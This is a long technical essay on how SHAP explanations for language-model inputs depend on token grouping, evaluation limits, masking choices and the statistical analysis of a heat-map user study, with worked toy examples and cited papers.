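People who work on the package disagree about what to call the resulting values. SHAP's reference documentation calls them Owen values. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, argues that they are a special case of Winter values, and attributes the confusion to game theorists often describing Winter values as recursive Owen values. A pull request to SHAP proposed adding both kinds for user-chosen groups. SHAP's later notebook, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, labels the Partition explainer's output "Old binary winter values",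 and SHAP's *Release notes* now list maintenance work on a "coalition explainer". "Winter values" is the more exact name for a tree with several levels, though the two values are the same for three tokens with one pair.

A model might output 1 if "in" and at least one of "New" and "York" are present, and 0 otherwise. The three tokens can be added in six orders. Adding "in" changes the output from 0 to 1 in four of them, while "New" and "York" each do so in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for "in" and 1/6 each for "New" and "York".

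If "New" and "York" form a group, "in" can no longer be added between them. "In" completes the requirement in two of the four remaining orders, and "New" and "York" complete it in one each.

| Grouping | "in" | "New" | "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| "in", then "New York" as a pair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "in New" as a pair, then "York" | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Fulop works through the first two rows with image features and prefers the second, because two interchangeable features then split the credit that one would get. That is reasonable for a question about the phrase. But a program that pairs tokens from the left would produce the third row, where "York" gets no credit even though the model treats "New" and "York" the same.

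If the word "now" is added to the start of the text and the model ignores it, the pairs become "now in" and "New York", and the score of "York" rises from 0 to 1/4. By contrast, adding a word that the model ignores never changes the plain Shapley values of the other words.

The tree affects SHAP values only when some change in output depends on three or more tokens. The reverse of every permitted order is also permitted, so each token in a pair still comes last half of the time and gets half of a two-token interaction. Partition SHAP and ordinary Shapley values therefore agree for linear models, as the reference page notes, but they may not agree for language models.

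### The evaluation budget

Partition SHAP saves time, but the number of model runs still grows quickly with the depth of the tree. The program runs the model on two masked texts to open a group in one context, and the number of contexts doubles at each level, so a group d levels below the top takes 2 × 2^d runs. The printed tree for "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", which has 11 visible tokens, takes 494 runs in total. About three quarters of these are repeats, because markers the tokenizer adds at the start and end of the text occupy the top two levels of the tree.

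SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for the method, sets a default limit of 500 runs. The example just fits within that limit, but a 16-token sentence in a perfectly balanced tree, with the same two markers, would need 686 runs.

The program first opens the groups with the largest weighted changes in output. When it reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining credit on the groups it hasn't finished opening. The developers say in the notebook that this happens often. They consider it acceptable for text, where credit for a continuous stretch makes sense, but potentially undesirable for tables. They add that with no limit, Partition SHAP gives the same answer as the package's other explainers on the same tree.

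A heat map still needs a number for each token. In the source file, the function lower_credit passes a group's leftover credit down the tree in proportion to the number of tokens in each branch. Every token in the group therefore gets an equal share of that credit, regardless of its effect on the model's output.

We can compare the earlier model with one that outputs 1 only if "in" and "York" are both present, so "New" has no effect. We assume that "New York" forms a pair in both cases.

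| Words the model needs | Is the pair opened? | "in" | "New" | "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" and either other word | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "in" and either other word | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "in" and "York" | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "in" and "York" | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the program stops at the pair without splitting it, "New" gets 0.25 even in a model that ignores it. This breaks the dummy axiom and makes the two models look identical. A three-token text would not exhaust the limit, but a pair deep in the tree of a long sentence can be left unsplit in the same way.

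In a sentiment model example from the debugging notes, "great" and "movie" both scored 3.8936163. "What" and "a" each scored 1.2201888, and the six tokens after the exclamation mark each scored −0.16747759, so "no" scored the same as the full stop. Scores that agree to seven decimal places strongly suggest that the program stopped at the group, and the notes attribute such sharing to the limit. The scores still add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline, so checking efficiency would not reveal the problem.

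SHAP's own text plot reveals this interdependence by merging tokens into one coloured block when nearly all of their credit belongs to the group. It labels the block with its total credit and the number of tokens, so "Great movie" would appear as a single block marked 7.787 / 2. Anyone who exports the token scores and colours the words in another interface loses that warning.

### What happens to hidden tokens

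According to its reference page, SHAP's text masker replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's own mask token, if there is one, and otherwise with three dots. It produces one masked text for each subset of tokens and does not average over possible replacements.

Another setting replaces several consecutive hidden tokens with a single placeholder. This alone can create an interaction between neighbouring tokens. Suppose a model ignores all words and adds 0.1 to its output for each placeholder in the text.

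| Visible in "New York" | One placeholder per token | Consecutive placeholders collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "New" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "York" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With one placeholder per token, revealing either word always lowers the output by 0.1, so the words don't interact. When adjacent placeholders are collapsed into one, the first word revealed doesn't change the output and the second lowers it by 0.1. Each word's contribution now depends on whether its neighbour is visible, and its SHAP value is −0.05.

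In a three-word text, collapsing also makes a word's score depend on its position. Revealing the middle word first splits one placeholder into two, which raises the output, and revealing it last removes a placeholder, which lowers it. These effects cancel out, so the middle word gets 0. The outer words get −0.05 each, so collapsing alone doesn't favour the left or the right.

The setting defaults to "auto", which doesn't always collapse placeholders. In the debugging notes, the program put a separate placeholder in each gap for DistilBERT.

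### Adding word pieces together

Grouping helps with words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Fulop notes, from a theorem of Winter's, that a group's total in a nested tree doesn't depend on how the tree divides the group further down. So if the pieces of a word form their own group, their scores add up to what the word would get as a single token. In the earlier example of a word split into two fragments, pairing the fragments lowers the word's total from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as the other word's.

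The advantage disappears when the budget runs out one level higher. Suppose a closed group has 0.6 of leftover credit and contains one word split into two tokens and another word that is a single token. Each token gets 0.2, so the split word totals 0.4 and the other word 0.2.

### The claim about correlated groups

The reference page in SHAP's documentation claims that if the tree puts correlated features together, their group always gets the credit it would have had as a single feature. The group's total therefore doesn't depend on how the model behaves when the program breaks the correlation by showing one feature without the other.

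This is right about the total. To compute the total for "New York" as a group, the program always shows or hides both words together. But to divide that total between the words, it has to show "New" without "York" and the reverse. The outputs of the two models in the budget table differ only when "in" and "New" are visible and "York" is hidden. The pair's total is therefore 0.5 for both models, but the split is 0.25 and 0.25 for one and 0 and 0.5 for the other.

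The protection also covers only the groups in the tree. For text, the program doesn't measure which words are correlated. The name "Yiling He" had no group of its own, so in that sentence the protection would cover "is Yiling" but not the name.

These details could matter for the user study, in which the influence of a neighbouring word's colour changed sides. It's unclear whether they apply, because Jacovi and colleagues don't name the program or report its evaluation limit or mask settings. If they used the package's defaults on long Wikipedia sentences, some neighbouring words probably got identical scores because the program stopped before splitting their group, but this is a guess without the settings.

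### Groups based on grammar

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains a language model's next-word predictions using a tree based on grammar instead of pairs counted from the left. In this dependency tree, each word hangs from the word it modifies or completes. The method tests a word only alongside permitted sets, which contain every word above a given level of the tree and any selection of words from that level. It then takes a simple average of the word's contributions to the permitted sets at its own level and above. A weighted version divides the score by the word's level, so words near the top count for more.

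The method does not satisfy efficiency, and its scores depend heavily on the grammatical analysis. For the model that needs "in" and either of the other words, one common analysis treats "in" and "New" as dependents of "York", which gives scores of 2/3 for "in" and 0 for "New" and "York". Another treats "York" as a dependent of "in" and "New" as a dependent of "York", which gives 0 for "in", 1/3 for "New" and 1/2 for "York". Linguists use both analyses, and the choice can determine whether "in", the most important word, gets most of the credit or none.

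Amara and colleagues tested the methods by keeping the top-scoring half of each sentence's words and measuring how far the model's ten most likely predictions moved. Lower numbers are better. These are the results on one of their three datasets, ROCStories, which consists of short everyday stories:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.657 | 0.578 |
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.705 | 0.253 |
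| Sampled Shapley values | 0.723 | 0.284 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.667 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.612 | 0.357 |

SyntaxShap beat Partition SHAP on both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B across all three datasets. On Mistral 7B, Partition SHAP did about as well as random scores. On GPT-2, replacing one word at a time beat both methods, so the results don't show that grammatical groups are generally best. Methods also score well on this test by finding a set of words that preserves a prediction, which is a different task from measuring what each word contributes.

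### Windows, random answers and generated tokens

Explaining a chatbot's output takes a lot of computation because each subset of the prompt requires another run of a large model. To reduce the number of runs, Naudot and colleagues propose sliding a window along the prompt one feature at a time. Their method varies which features inside the window are hidden and leaves the rest of the prompt visible. Each feature's score is its average over the windows that contain it. The scores range from the leave-one-out effect, when the window holds one feature, to the ordinary Shapley value, when it spans the whole prompt.

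The shortcut gives neighbouring tokens unequal credit. With a window of two on the same three-token game, "in" gets 1, "New" gets 1/4 and "York" gets 1/2. "New" and "York" play the same role in the model, but "New" is in two windows and "York" in only one. "York" is always visible in the first window, so "New" adds nothing. Naudot and colleagues use a four-feature example to prove that the method breaks both symmetry and efficiency. Their printed numbers omit the features outside the window, which their algorithm includes, but adding them leads to the same conclusion.

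They also show that ordinary Shapley values keep the symmetry and dummy properties when a model's answers are random. This guarantee applies only if the observed outputs happen to match. A word that has no effect on the answer probabilities can still get a nonzero score, because two random answers can differ.

Generated text also raises the question of which tokens should be players at all. Each token a chatbot writes is an output, but it then becomes an input to the next prediction. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every explanation should specify five things:

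- the model score it explains
- what it holds fixed
- the output in question
- the process that generated the output
- the features that can receive credit

Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." There are two correct explanations for "noir", each for a different question. If all earlier tokens can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict that "noir" comes next, whereas most goes to "black" if only the prompt can receive credit.

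Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain a language model's answers to 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens were eligible for credit, the tokens the model had generated received 29% and the question received 25%. Concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might attribute the error to the model's earlier words without checking which part of the source document contributed.

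The experiment didn't use SHAP, so its percentages may not apply to SHAP values, but the choice of players affects Shapley values too. If "in" is always visible in the three-token game, "New" and "York" are the only players, and either one is enough to produce an output of 1. Each then gets 1/2 instead of 1/6, although the model hasn't changed.

Nguyen also handles hidden words differently from Naudot and colleagues. Naudot and colleagues have the model write a new answer for each subset, then score how similar it is to the original answer. Nguyen recommends calculating how probable the original answer remains when parts of the prompt are missing, since a new answer addresses a different question. If the similarity score ignores phrasing, a prompt word that affects only the phrasing could score close to zero with Naudot and colleagues' method and highly with Nguyen's.

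## How correlated scores can shift an effect between neighbours

Coupling, correlated inputs and token groups all affect SHAP values while the software calculates them. In the user study, these values then became predictors in a second analysis, which estimated how the colours of neighbouring words affect people's ratings. If the scores of neighbouring words are correlated, for whatever reason, this can cause problems in the second analysis.

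Participants saw only words and colours, so dependence among SHAP values could change their ratings only by changing which colours appear side by side or which words get the strong colours. It could also leave the ratings unchanged but make the analysis less reliable. Jacovi and colleagues suggested dependence as the reason the neighbour effect moved from left to right, but they didn't say which of these possibilities they meant.

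### Correlated scores without coupling

The SHAP values of two inputs can be correlated even in a purely additive model, so correlation alone doesn't show that the model couples them. If a model outputs f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the marginal SHAP value of x₁ is f₁(x₁) minus the average of f₁ over the data, which doesn't depend on x₂. But if the two inputs tend to raise the output in the same cases, their SHAP values will still be correlated.

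In the earlier collection of 100 recipes, half contain "salt" and half contain "pepper", but only 10 contain one without the other. Suppose a model adds 0.2 for each of these words. The marginal SHAP value for "salt" is then +0.1 in every recipe with salt and −0.1 in every recipe without it, regardless of pepper. The same holds for "pepper". The two values have the same sign in 90 recipes and opposite signs in 10, so their correlation is 0.8, although there is no coupling.

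The scores of neighbouring words in a heat map could be correlated for the same reason. A fact checker that adds a fixed amount for every word in a name would give high scores to both words of "New Zealand" and low scores to both words of "such as".

SHAP values can also be coupled when they are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and have the same sign a quarter of the time, and a model outputs x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Each marginal SHAP value includes half of the interaction, which adds positive covariance between the two values. The negative correlation between the inputs adds an equal amount of negative covariance, so the SHAP values have a correlation of zero.

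*Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate these cases. The method collects a feature's SHAP values from all samples into one vector and splits it into three parts relative to another feature. Synergy is the part that aligns with the interaction between the two features, redundancy is the part that duplicates the other feature's information, and independence is the rest.

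They tested this on 1,000 artificial cases in which x₃ was a copy of x₂. The model multiplied a sine of x₁ by a sine of the average of x₂ and x₃. The measured redundancy between x₂ and x₃ was 100%, with no synergy. For x₁ and x₂, synergy was 100% in one direction and 79% in the other.

The method can therefore distinguish shared information from joint action in a clear case. But a synergy of zero doesn't prove that a model is additive. This model puts x₂ and x₃ inside the same sine function, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

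### Leaving out a neighbour

Correlated scores can reverse an apparent effect if the analysis leaves one of them out. Let L and R be the saliencies of a word's left and right neighbours, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Suppose people's ratings of the word follow this rule (the numbers are invented):

$$\text{rating} = 1.0\,L - 0.5\,R + \text{noise}$$

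A darker right neighbour lowers the rating, but an analyst who includes only R would conclude that it raises the rating. When R is 1, L is 0.8 on average, so the average rating is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3.

| Predictors in the analysis | Slope for left | Slope for right |
|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Right neighbour only | – | +0.3 |
| Left neighbour only | 0.6 | – |

When R is the only predictor, its fitted slope is its true slope plus r times the true slope of L, where r is the correlation between L and R. In this example, the fitted slope changes sign once r exceeds 0.5.

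If the analyst includes both neighbours in a correct linear model, the bias disappears. The estimates are right on average, but less precise. Only 36% of the variation in R is separate from L, so the variance of each estimated slope is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.64} \approx 2.78$$

If precision depended only on the number of ratings, 36 participants would provide about as much information on each slope as 13 would with uncorrelated scores.

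If the estimated slope for the left neighbour is too low, the one for the right neighbour is also probably too high. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is therefore three times that of their sum, whereas the two would be equal if the scores were uncorrelated. An experiment could show that neighbours matter without showing which one does.

Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn’t a disease that needs curing*, argues that researchers worry too much about correlated predictors. He attributes the problems to mental shortcuts in interpreting the results, and says common remedies only avoid them by biasing the estimates. The example supports his criticism of these remedies, because dropping L would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

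Correlation alone therefore causes imprecision. It can reverse the apparent effects by chance in one sample, but it doesn't systematically favour the right neighbour. Jacovi and colleagues included terms for both neighbours, so a systematic shift in their results would need another cause.

### Terms that shrink to zero

The fitting procedure can remove a neighbour from the model even when the researchers include it. The R Project's *Generalized Additive Model Selection* explains how terms are removed in mgcv, the R package that Schuff and colleagues used for the 2022 study. An ordinary smoothing penalty usually can't remove a term, because it doesn't penalise shapes that are already completely smooth, such as a straight line. A second penalty acts on those shapes, and when both penalties are large enough, the whole term becomes zero.

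Schuff and colleagues used this double penalty. Jacovi and colleagues don't mention it, but they probably used it too, since several of their terms, including both left terms with SHAP values, have 0.00 effective degrees of freedom.

When the scores of two neighbours are correlated, removing the weaker term moves part of its effect to the other term. If both neighbours had a true slope of 0.1 and their scores were correlated at 0.8, removing the left term would raise the right slope to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Two equal effects would then look like one effect on the right. In another sample, the procedure might remove the right term instead.

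This explanation fits the study imperfectly because the left and right chunk terms mostly apply to different ratings. In the phrase "in New York since", the left chunk term applies when people rate "York", whose right neighbour, "since", is outside the chunk. If the procedure removed a real effect of "New" on "York", the effect could therefore move to the right non-chunk term, but that term was not significant with SHAP values.

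The right chunk term applies to ratings of "New", whose left neighbour is "in". It could absorb an effect only from the left non-chunk term, which produced contrast with random scores. A positive correlation between the scores of "in" and "York" might explain some of the contrast in the SHAP result, but not the assimilation at low saliency. That correlation may also be weak, because the two words are not adjacent.

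Some evidence suggests that the double penalty works reasonably well. *Spike-and-Slab Priors for Function Selection in Structured Additive Regression Models* (2011) compared several methods on simulated data with dependent inputs. When the data were noisy, the double penalty came a close second at selecting the right terms, but its predictions were much worse. A flattened curve shows only that there was too little evidence to keep the term, so the neighbour may still have had an effect.

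### Overlap between smooth terms

Two terms can overlap even if their inputs have no linear correlation. Statisticians call this overlap concurvity, which the R Project's *GAM concurvity measures* defines as occurring when some smooth terms in a model could approximate another. For example, if L is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and R is always (L − 0.5)², their correlation is zero, but a curve in L can reproduce R exactly.

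*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) points out that with perfect concurvity, an analyst can add certain combinations of curves to a fitted model without changing its fit. Suppose the left and right neighbours (L and R) always had the same colour. Adding 0.3 × L to the model and subtracting 0.3 × R would leave every prediction unchanged but move some of the apparent influence from one side to the other. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) therefore treats concurvity as a form of non-identifiability, meaning that different sets of curves fit the data equally well.

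A model can predict ratings well and still assign an effect to the wrong neighbour. In simulations for *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013), the overall estimates of nearly all methods stayed fairly accurate as concurvity increased.

Some of the overlap between terms in the user study's model doesn't depend on SHAP. In their results table, Jacovi and colleagues label the neighbour surfaces "te", mgcv's name for a full surface. Such a surface can include patterns that depend only on the rated word's own saliency, which the model also fits with a separate curve.

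The right chunk surface could therefore partly reflect how people respond to the colour of words that begin a phrase, such as "New" or "ice", rather than to the next word. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers report that the effect also changes with the neighbour's saliency. Schuff and colleagues avoided this ambiguity for their pairs of factors by separating each factor's own effect from the interaction.

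mgcv measures concurvity with three indices that run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (no way to tell the terms apart). Each is based on how much of a term lies within the range of shapes that the other terms can produce. *check concurvity*, the code for an R function, converts the worst-case index c into a variance inflation factor of 1/(1 − c). An index of 0.64 gives 2.78, as in the linear example.

Jacovi and colleagues don't report these indices, but other researchers could calculate them from the released data and code.

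### The difference between a word and its neighbour

The neighbour terms in the study use the difference d = n − s, where n is the neighbour's saliency and s is the rated word's. If both have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, the variance of d is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², so its standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The more strongly neighbouring scores correlate, the smaller the differences between them. These are the results for σ = 1:

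| Correlation r between word and neighbour | Spread of d | Correlation between d and s | Variance of neighbour slope, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.32 | 2.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 10.26 |

Taking differences creates correlations even when the scores are random and independent. In that case, d has a correlation of −0.71 with the rated word's saliency, because a dark word tends to be darker than its neighbours. The left and right differences have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, because both subtract the same s.

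In a linear model, replacing the neighbour's saliency n with the difference d = n − s, where s is the word's own saliency, doesn't change the neighbour's slope. A rating of 1.0s + 0.2n becomes 1.2s + 0.2d, so only the slope for the word's own saliency changes. With penalised surfaces, the two versions can give different results because the penalties apply to different shapes.

The word's saliency also limits the difference. A word with a saliency of 0.1 can have a neighbour up to 0.9 darker but at most 0.1 paler. The assimilation that Jacovi and colleagues found at low saliency must therefore come almost entirely from neighbours darker than the rated word. Any part of the surface that covers a pale word with a much paler neighbour is extrapolation.

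If the software that computed the SHAP values did not split some pairs of words, the two words in each of those pairs would have the same score and d would be zero. Such pairs would provide no information about how people respond to differences between neighbours.

### Skewed scores and rare differences

Unlike the SHAP values, the random scores covered the colour range evenly. Two independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by more than 0.5 in 25% of cases. If saliencies instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.15, so most were small, two independent scores would differ by more than 0.5 in only about 3.6% of cases.

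Suppose that one rating in ten in the study concerns a word with a right neighbour in its chunk. With 64 participants and evenly spread scores, about 240 of these ratings would involve a difference above 0.5. With 36 participants and the skewed scores, about 19 would, so a few unusual words could determine the shape of a large part of the surface.

These proportions are invented, since Jacovi and colleagues don't report how many ratings involve large differences within chunks. But skew is one of the more plausible explanations, because it doesn't require any dependence between neighbouring scores and would affect the regions where a neighbour's colour stands out most. It could easily make an effect disappear or distort its shape, but it doesn't by itself explain why the surviving effect is on the right.

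### Words that matter to the reader

Readers' own opinions of the words influenced ratings in the 2022 study. These opinions could also bias the analysis, because SHAP values, unlike random scores, may be systematically linked to them.

For example, one participant in that study rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 although it was red, because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. An analysis that leaves out such opinions may attribute their effect to the colour of a neighbouring token.

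Suppose each one-unit increase in a reader's own opinion of a word raises its rating by 0.5. Suppose also that, among words with the same saliency, each one-unit increase in the right neighbour's SHAP value goes with a 0.4 increase in that opinion. The estimated slope for the right neighbour would then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if every reader ignored its colour. If the scores were random, both the 0.4 and the slope would be 0.

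This could happen with phrases such as "ice hockey". A reader might consider "ice" important because the sentence is about a sport, while a fact checker might give "hockey" a high SHAP value for the same reason. First words may depend more on their partners for meaning than second words do, which would make the effect appear on the right. This is a guess that the study can't test, because it didn't measure readers' opinions.

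The statistical model's controls, such as word frequency and grammatical role, may capture part of this influence, but the model doesn't adjust for individual words. SHAP values don't vary between participants, so everyone who rated "ice" in a given sentence saw the same colours around it. Adding participants would therefore not separate the effect of the colours from the effect of the word.

### Fewer participants and separate tests

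The smaller sample could explain why the left effect disappeared. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so they would be about a third larger with 36 participants than with 64. If we treat the left chunk result (p = 0.038) as an ordinary two-sided test, an effect of the same size would have a p value of about 0.12 in the smaller experiment. Even if that were the true size of the effect, the smaller experiment would have about a one in three chance of detecting it.

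Two weak effects can seem to change places by chance, although a smaller sample doesn't explain why a right effect appeared. Suppose both neighbours affected ratings equally in both experiments, and the larger experiment had a 50% chance of detecting each effect. The smaller one would then have about a 31% chance. If the tests were independent, one experiment would detect only the left effect and the other only the right about 11% of the time.

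Comparing p values across experiments makes such chance patterns look more meaningful than they are. Suppose the left effect is 0.50 in the first experiment, with a standard error of 0.24, and 0.20 in the second, with a standard error of 0.32. Only the first effect is significant (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.53 for the second), but the difference between them is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.40, which is well within the range of chance (p = 0.45).

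Schuff and colleagues found a similar case when they compared heat maps with bar charts. Early in the experiment, people seemed to underestimate importance with heat maps and overestimate it with bar charts. The two curves looked opposite, but when the researchers compared them directly, they found no significant difference.

The p values are also approximate. According to The R Project's *Summary for a GAM fit*, mgcv calculates them as if the correct smoothness of each curve were known exactly. They can be somewhat too low when the smoothness is uncertain, particularly with nested terms or high concurvity. The approximation is cruder for a term that can shrink to zero, according to the page's examples. All of these conditions may apply to the user study, where the left chunk result was only just significant.

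### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could use the released ratings for a cheaper check before recruiting new participants. They could take the real SHAP values, simulate many sets of ratings in which only the left neighbour has an effect, and run the original analysis on each set. If the results often showed an effect only on the right, the reversal could come from the analysis. If they rarely did, the reversal would more likely come from how people responded to the heat maps, or from their opinions of the words.

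A new experiment could then show people the same sentences with different kinds of scores. Real SHAP values differ from independent random scores in at least three ways, and two further conditions would each keep only one of them:

| Scores shown | Skewed | Neighbours correlated | Linked to the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SHAP values | Yes | Yes, if the SHAP values are | Yes |
| The same values, shuffled across the words of each sentence | Yes | Largely removed | No |
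| Random scores with matched correlation | No | Yes | No |
| Independent random scores | No | No | No |

To make the matched scores, the researchers would measure the correlation between neighbouring SHAP values, separately for chunks and for other pairs. They would then draw random scores with the same correlations but an even spread of colours. Each participant would get a new shuffle or draw, so that no word kept the same colour throughout the experiment.

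If correlation between neighbouring colours moves the effect, the effect should appear on the right with the real SHAP values and the matched scores, but not with the shuffled values. If skew is responsible, the real and shuffled values should give the same result. If the effect appears on the right only with the real values, that would suggest the link between scores and words is responsible.

That last result would leave one possibility open, that skew and correlation produce the effect only in combination. To test this, the researchers could move a whole sequence of SHAP values from one sentence to another of the same length with chunks in the same positions. The sequence would keep its skew and correlation but lose its link to the words.

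One statistical model should include all the ratings, fit separate neighbour surfaces for each kind of score, and test the differences between them directly. Schuff and colleagues used this approach to compare their three ways of displaying scores. Each of their 60 participants saw all three displays, which reduces the influence of differences between people.

The experiment would need many more participants than the original. If the left chunk effect is as large as the random-score experiment suggests, it would need about 117 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the difference between a condition with this effect and one without it would take about 234 people per condition, if different people took part in each. These figures are probably too low, because estimates of effects that only just reach significance tend to be too large.

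Even clear evidence of correlation would not establish that coupling caused it, because an additive fact checker could produce the same colours if important words tend to occur together. To find out whether coupling is involved, researchers would have to run bart-large-mnli, the study's fact checker, on masked versions of the sentences and measure how strongly the words in each chunk interact.

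## When a SHAP value can be read as an independent effect

A SHAP value measures an independent effect only if the token adds the same amount to the output whichever other tokens are visible. An interaction in the model breaks this condition. The value function and the calculation can also break it, through the way the software fills in hidden tokens or groups tokens.

### Constant contributions

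The reading holds for every token in a text if the value function is additive:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

Revealing token i then adds a_i to the model's output, whichever other tokens are visible. Its effect when added alone, its leave-one-out effect and its SHAP value therefore all equal a_i.

A single token's SHAP value is an independent effect if the token has no Harsanyi dividend with any other token, even if the others interact. In "New York opened", a model might add 0.05 for "opened" whichever other tokens are present, while "New" and "York" interact strongly. Only the SHAP value of "opened" would then be an independent effect.

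It is tempting to test the condition by comparing the SHAP value with the other two quantities. This works for two tokens, where the three agree only if the interaction is zero. In a longer text they can agree by coincidence. Suppose a classifier scores how strongly a headline concerns finance, and the headline is "River bank loan":

| Words already visible | What "bank" adds | Weight in the SHAP value |
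|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| "loan" | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| "River" | −0.1 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1/3 |

All three quantities are 0.2, yet "bank" raises the output by 0.5 when only "loan" is present and lowers it when only "River" is present. If each contribution were 0.2 smaller, the SHAP value would be 0, but "bank" would still raise the output by 0.3 with "loan" alone and lower it by 0.3 with "River" alone. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) note in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can get a value of zero this way when it takes part in several interactions with opposite signs.

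A constant contribution is also specific to one text. Even if "good" adds 0.6 to every subset of the other tokens in "a good film", it may lower the output in "not a good film".

### Additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg connect the condition to generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The curves can bend or jump, but no input can change another input's curve. (The model of the ratings in the user study belongs to the same family, with some surfaces that combine two inputs.)

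Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values recover a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Each SHAP value is the height of the input's own curve relative to that curve's average. To test this, they trained a GAM and computed SHAP values with Kernel SHAP's default settings. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

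Conditional values recover a GAM only if the inputs are also independent. Bordt and von Luxburg's counterexample is the model x₁ + x₂ with correlated normal inputs. If x₁ = 1, the model adds 1 for x₁ whatever the value of x₂, but with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional value of x₁ is 1 when x₂ = 1 and 1.8 when x₂ = −1.

The closest equivalent for text is a classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word. Its SHAP values are independent effects on the log-odds scale if the same placeholder replaces every removed word, but not if the software explains probabilities or fills the gaps with likely words.

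Partition SHAP can stop before its calculation is finished, which is easy to overlook. If it reaches its evaluation limit before splitting a pair of words, it gives both words the same score, even if an additive model gives them different weights.

The recovery result also suggests a quick first check, which is to compare a word's SHAP values across texts. If a model only adds up word weights and the placeholder is fixed, a word has the same SHAP value in every text. If "York" gets 0.5 in one text and 0.2 in another, and sampling error is small, its value depends on context. Equal values in a few texts are much weaker evidence that the word has an independent effect, because interactions can cancel.

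Anyone who needs independent effects could use an additive model from the start. On four tabular data sets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that generalized additive models did fairly well against more complicated classifiers, though on the more complex data some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The loss of accuracy would probably be greater for text, because a model that only adds up word weights can't make "not" lower the score of "good" and raise that of "bad".

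### Small changes to an input

Even in an additive model, a SHAP value compares an input's actual value with a baseline, so it may not predict the effect of a smaller change.

Two models each have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and it keeps rising as the input passes 1. The second model's output starts at 0, climbs to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1, and keeps falling. The SHAP value is 1 in both cases, but raising the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

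Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this observation as a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers any method that is "complete" and "linear". Completeness is the efficiency property, measured from the average output over the baseline data. Linearity means that if a model has no interactions, each input's score depends only on that input's part of the model. Marginal SHAP values have both properties. Conditional values lack linearity when inputs are correlated, as the x₁ + x₂ example shows, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

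In the theorem, someone uses an input's score to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near that input, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour correctly, and sensitivity is the same for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so the two can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for each. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

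How far this applies to text depends on the premises:

- The proof assumes continuous inputs. A token that is either visible or hidden has no nearby values, so the theorem doesn't apply to the question of what happens if someone deletes it. Replacing "excellent" with "good" is closer to the theorem's subject. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.
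- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. This is usually true, since a baseline tends to be far from the input.
- The set of possible models must include certain piecewise linear functions, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
- The inference must work for every model in the set. A worst-case result of this kind doesn't show that SHAP fails for a typical model.

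Bilodeau and colleagues tested the last point by training ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. Five of the data sets were tables and three were images, and none contained text. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost all tests of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

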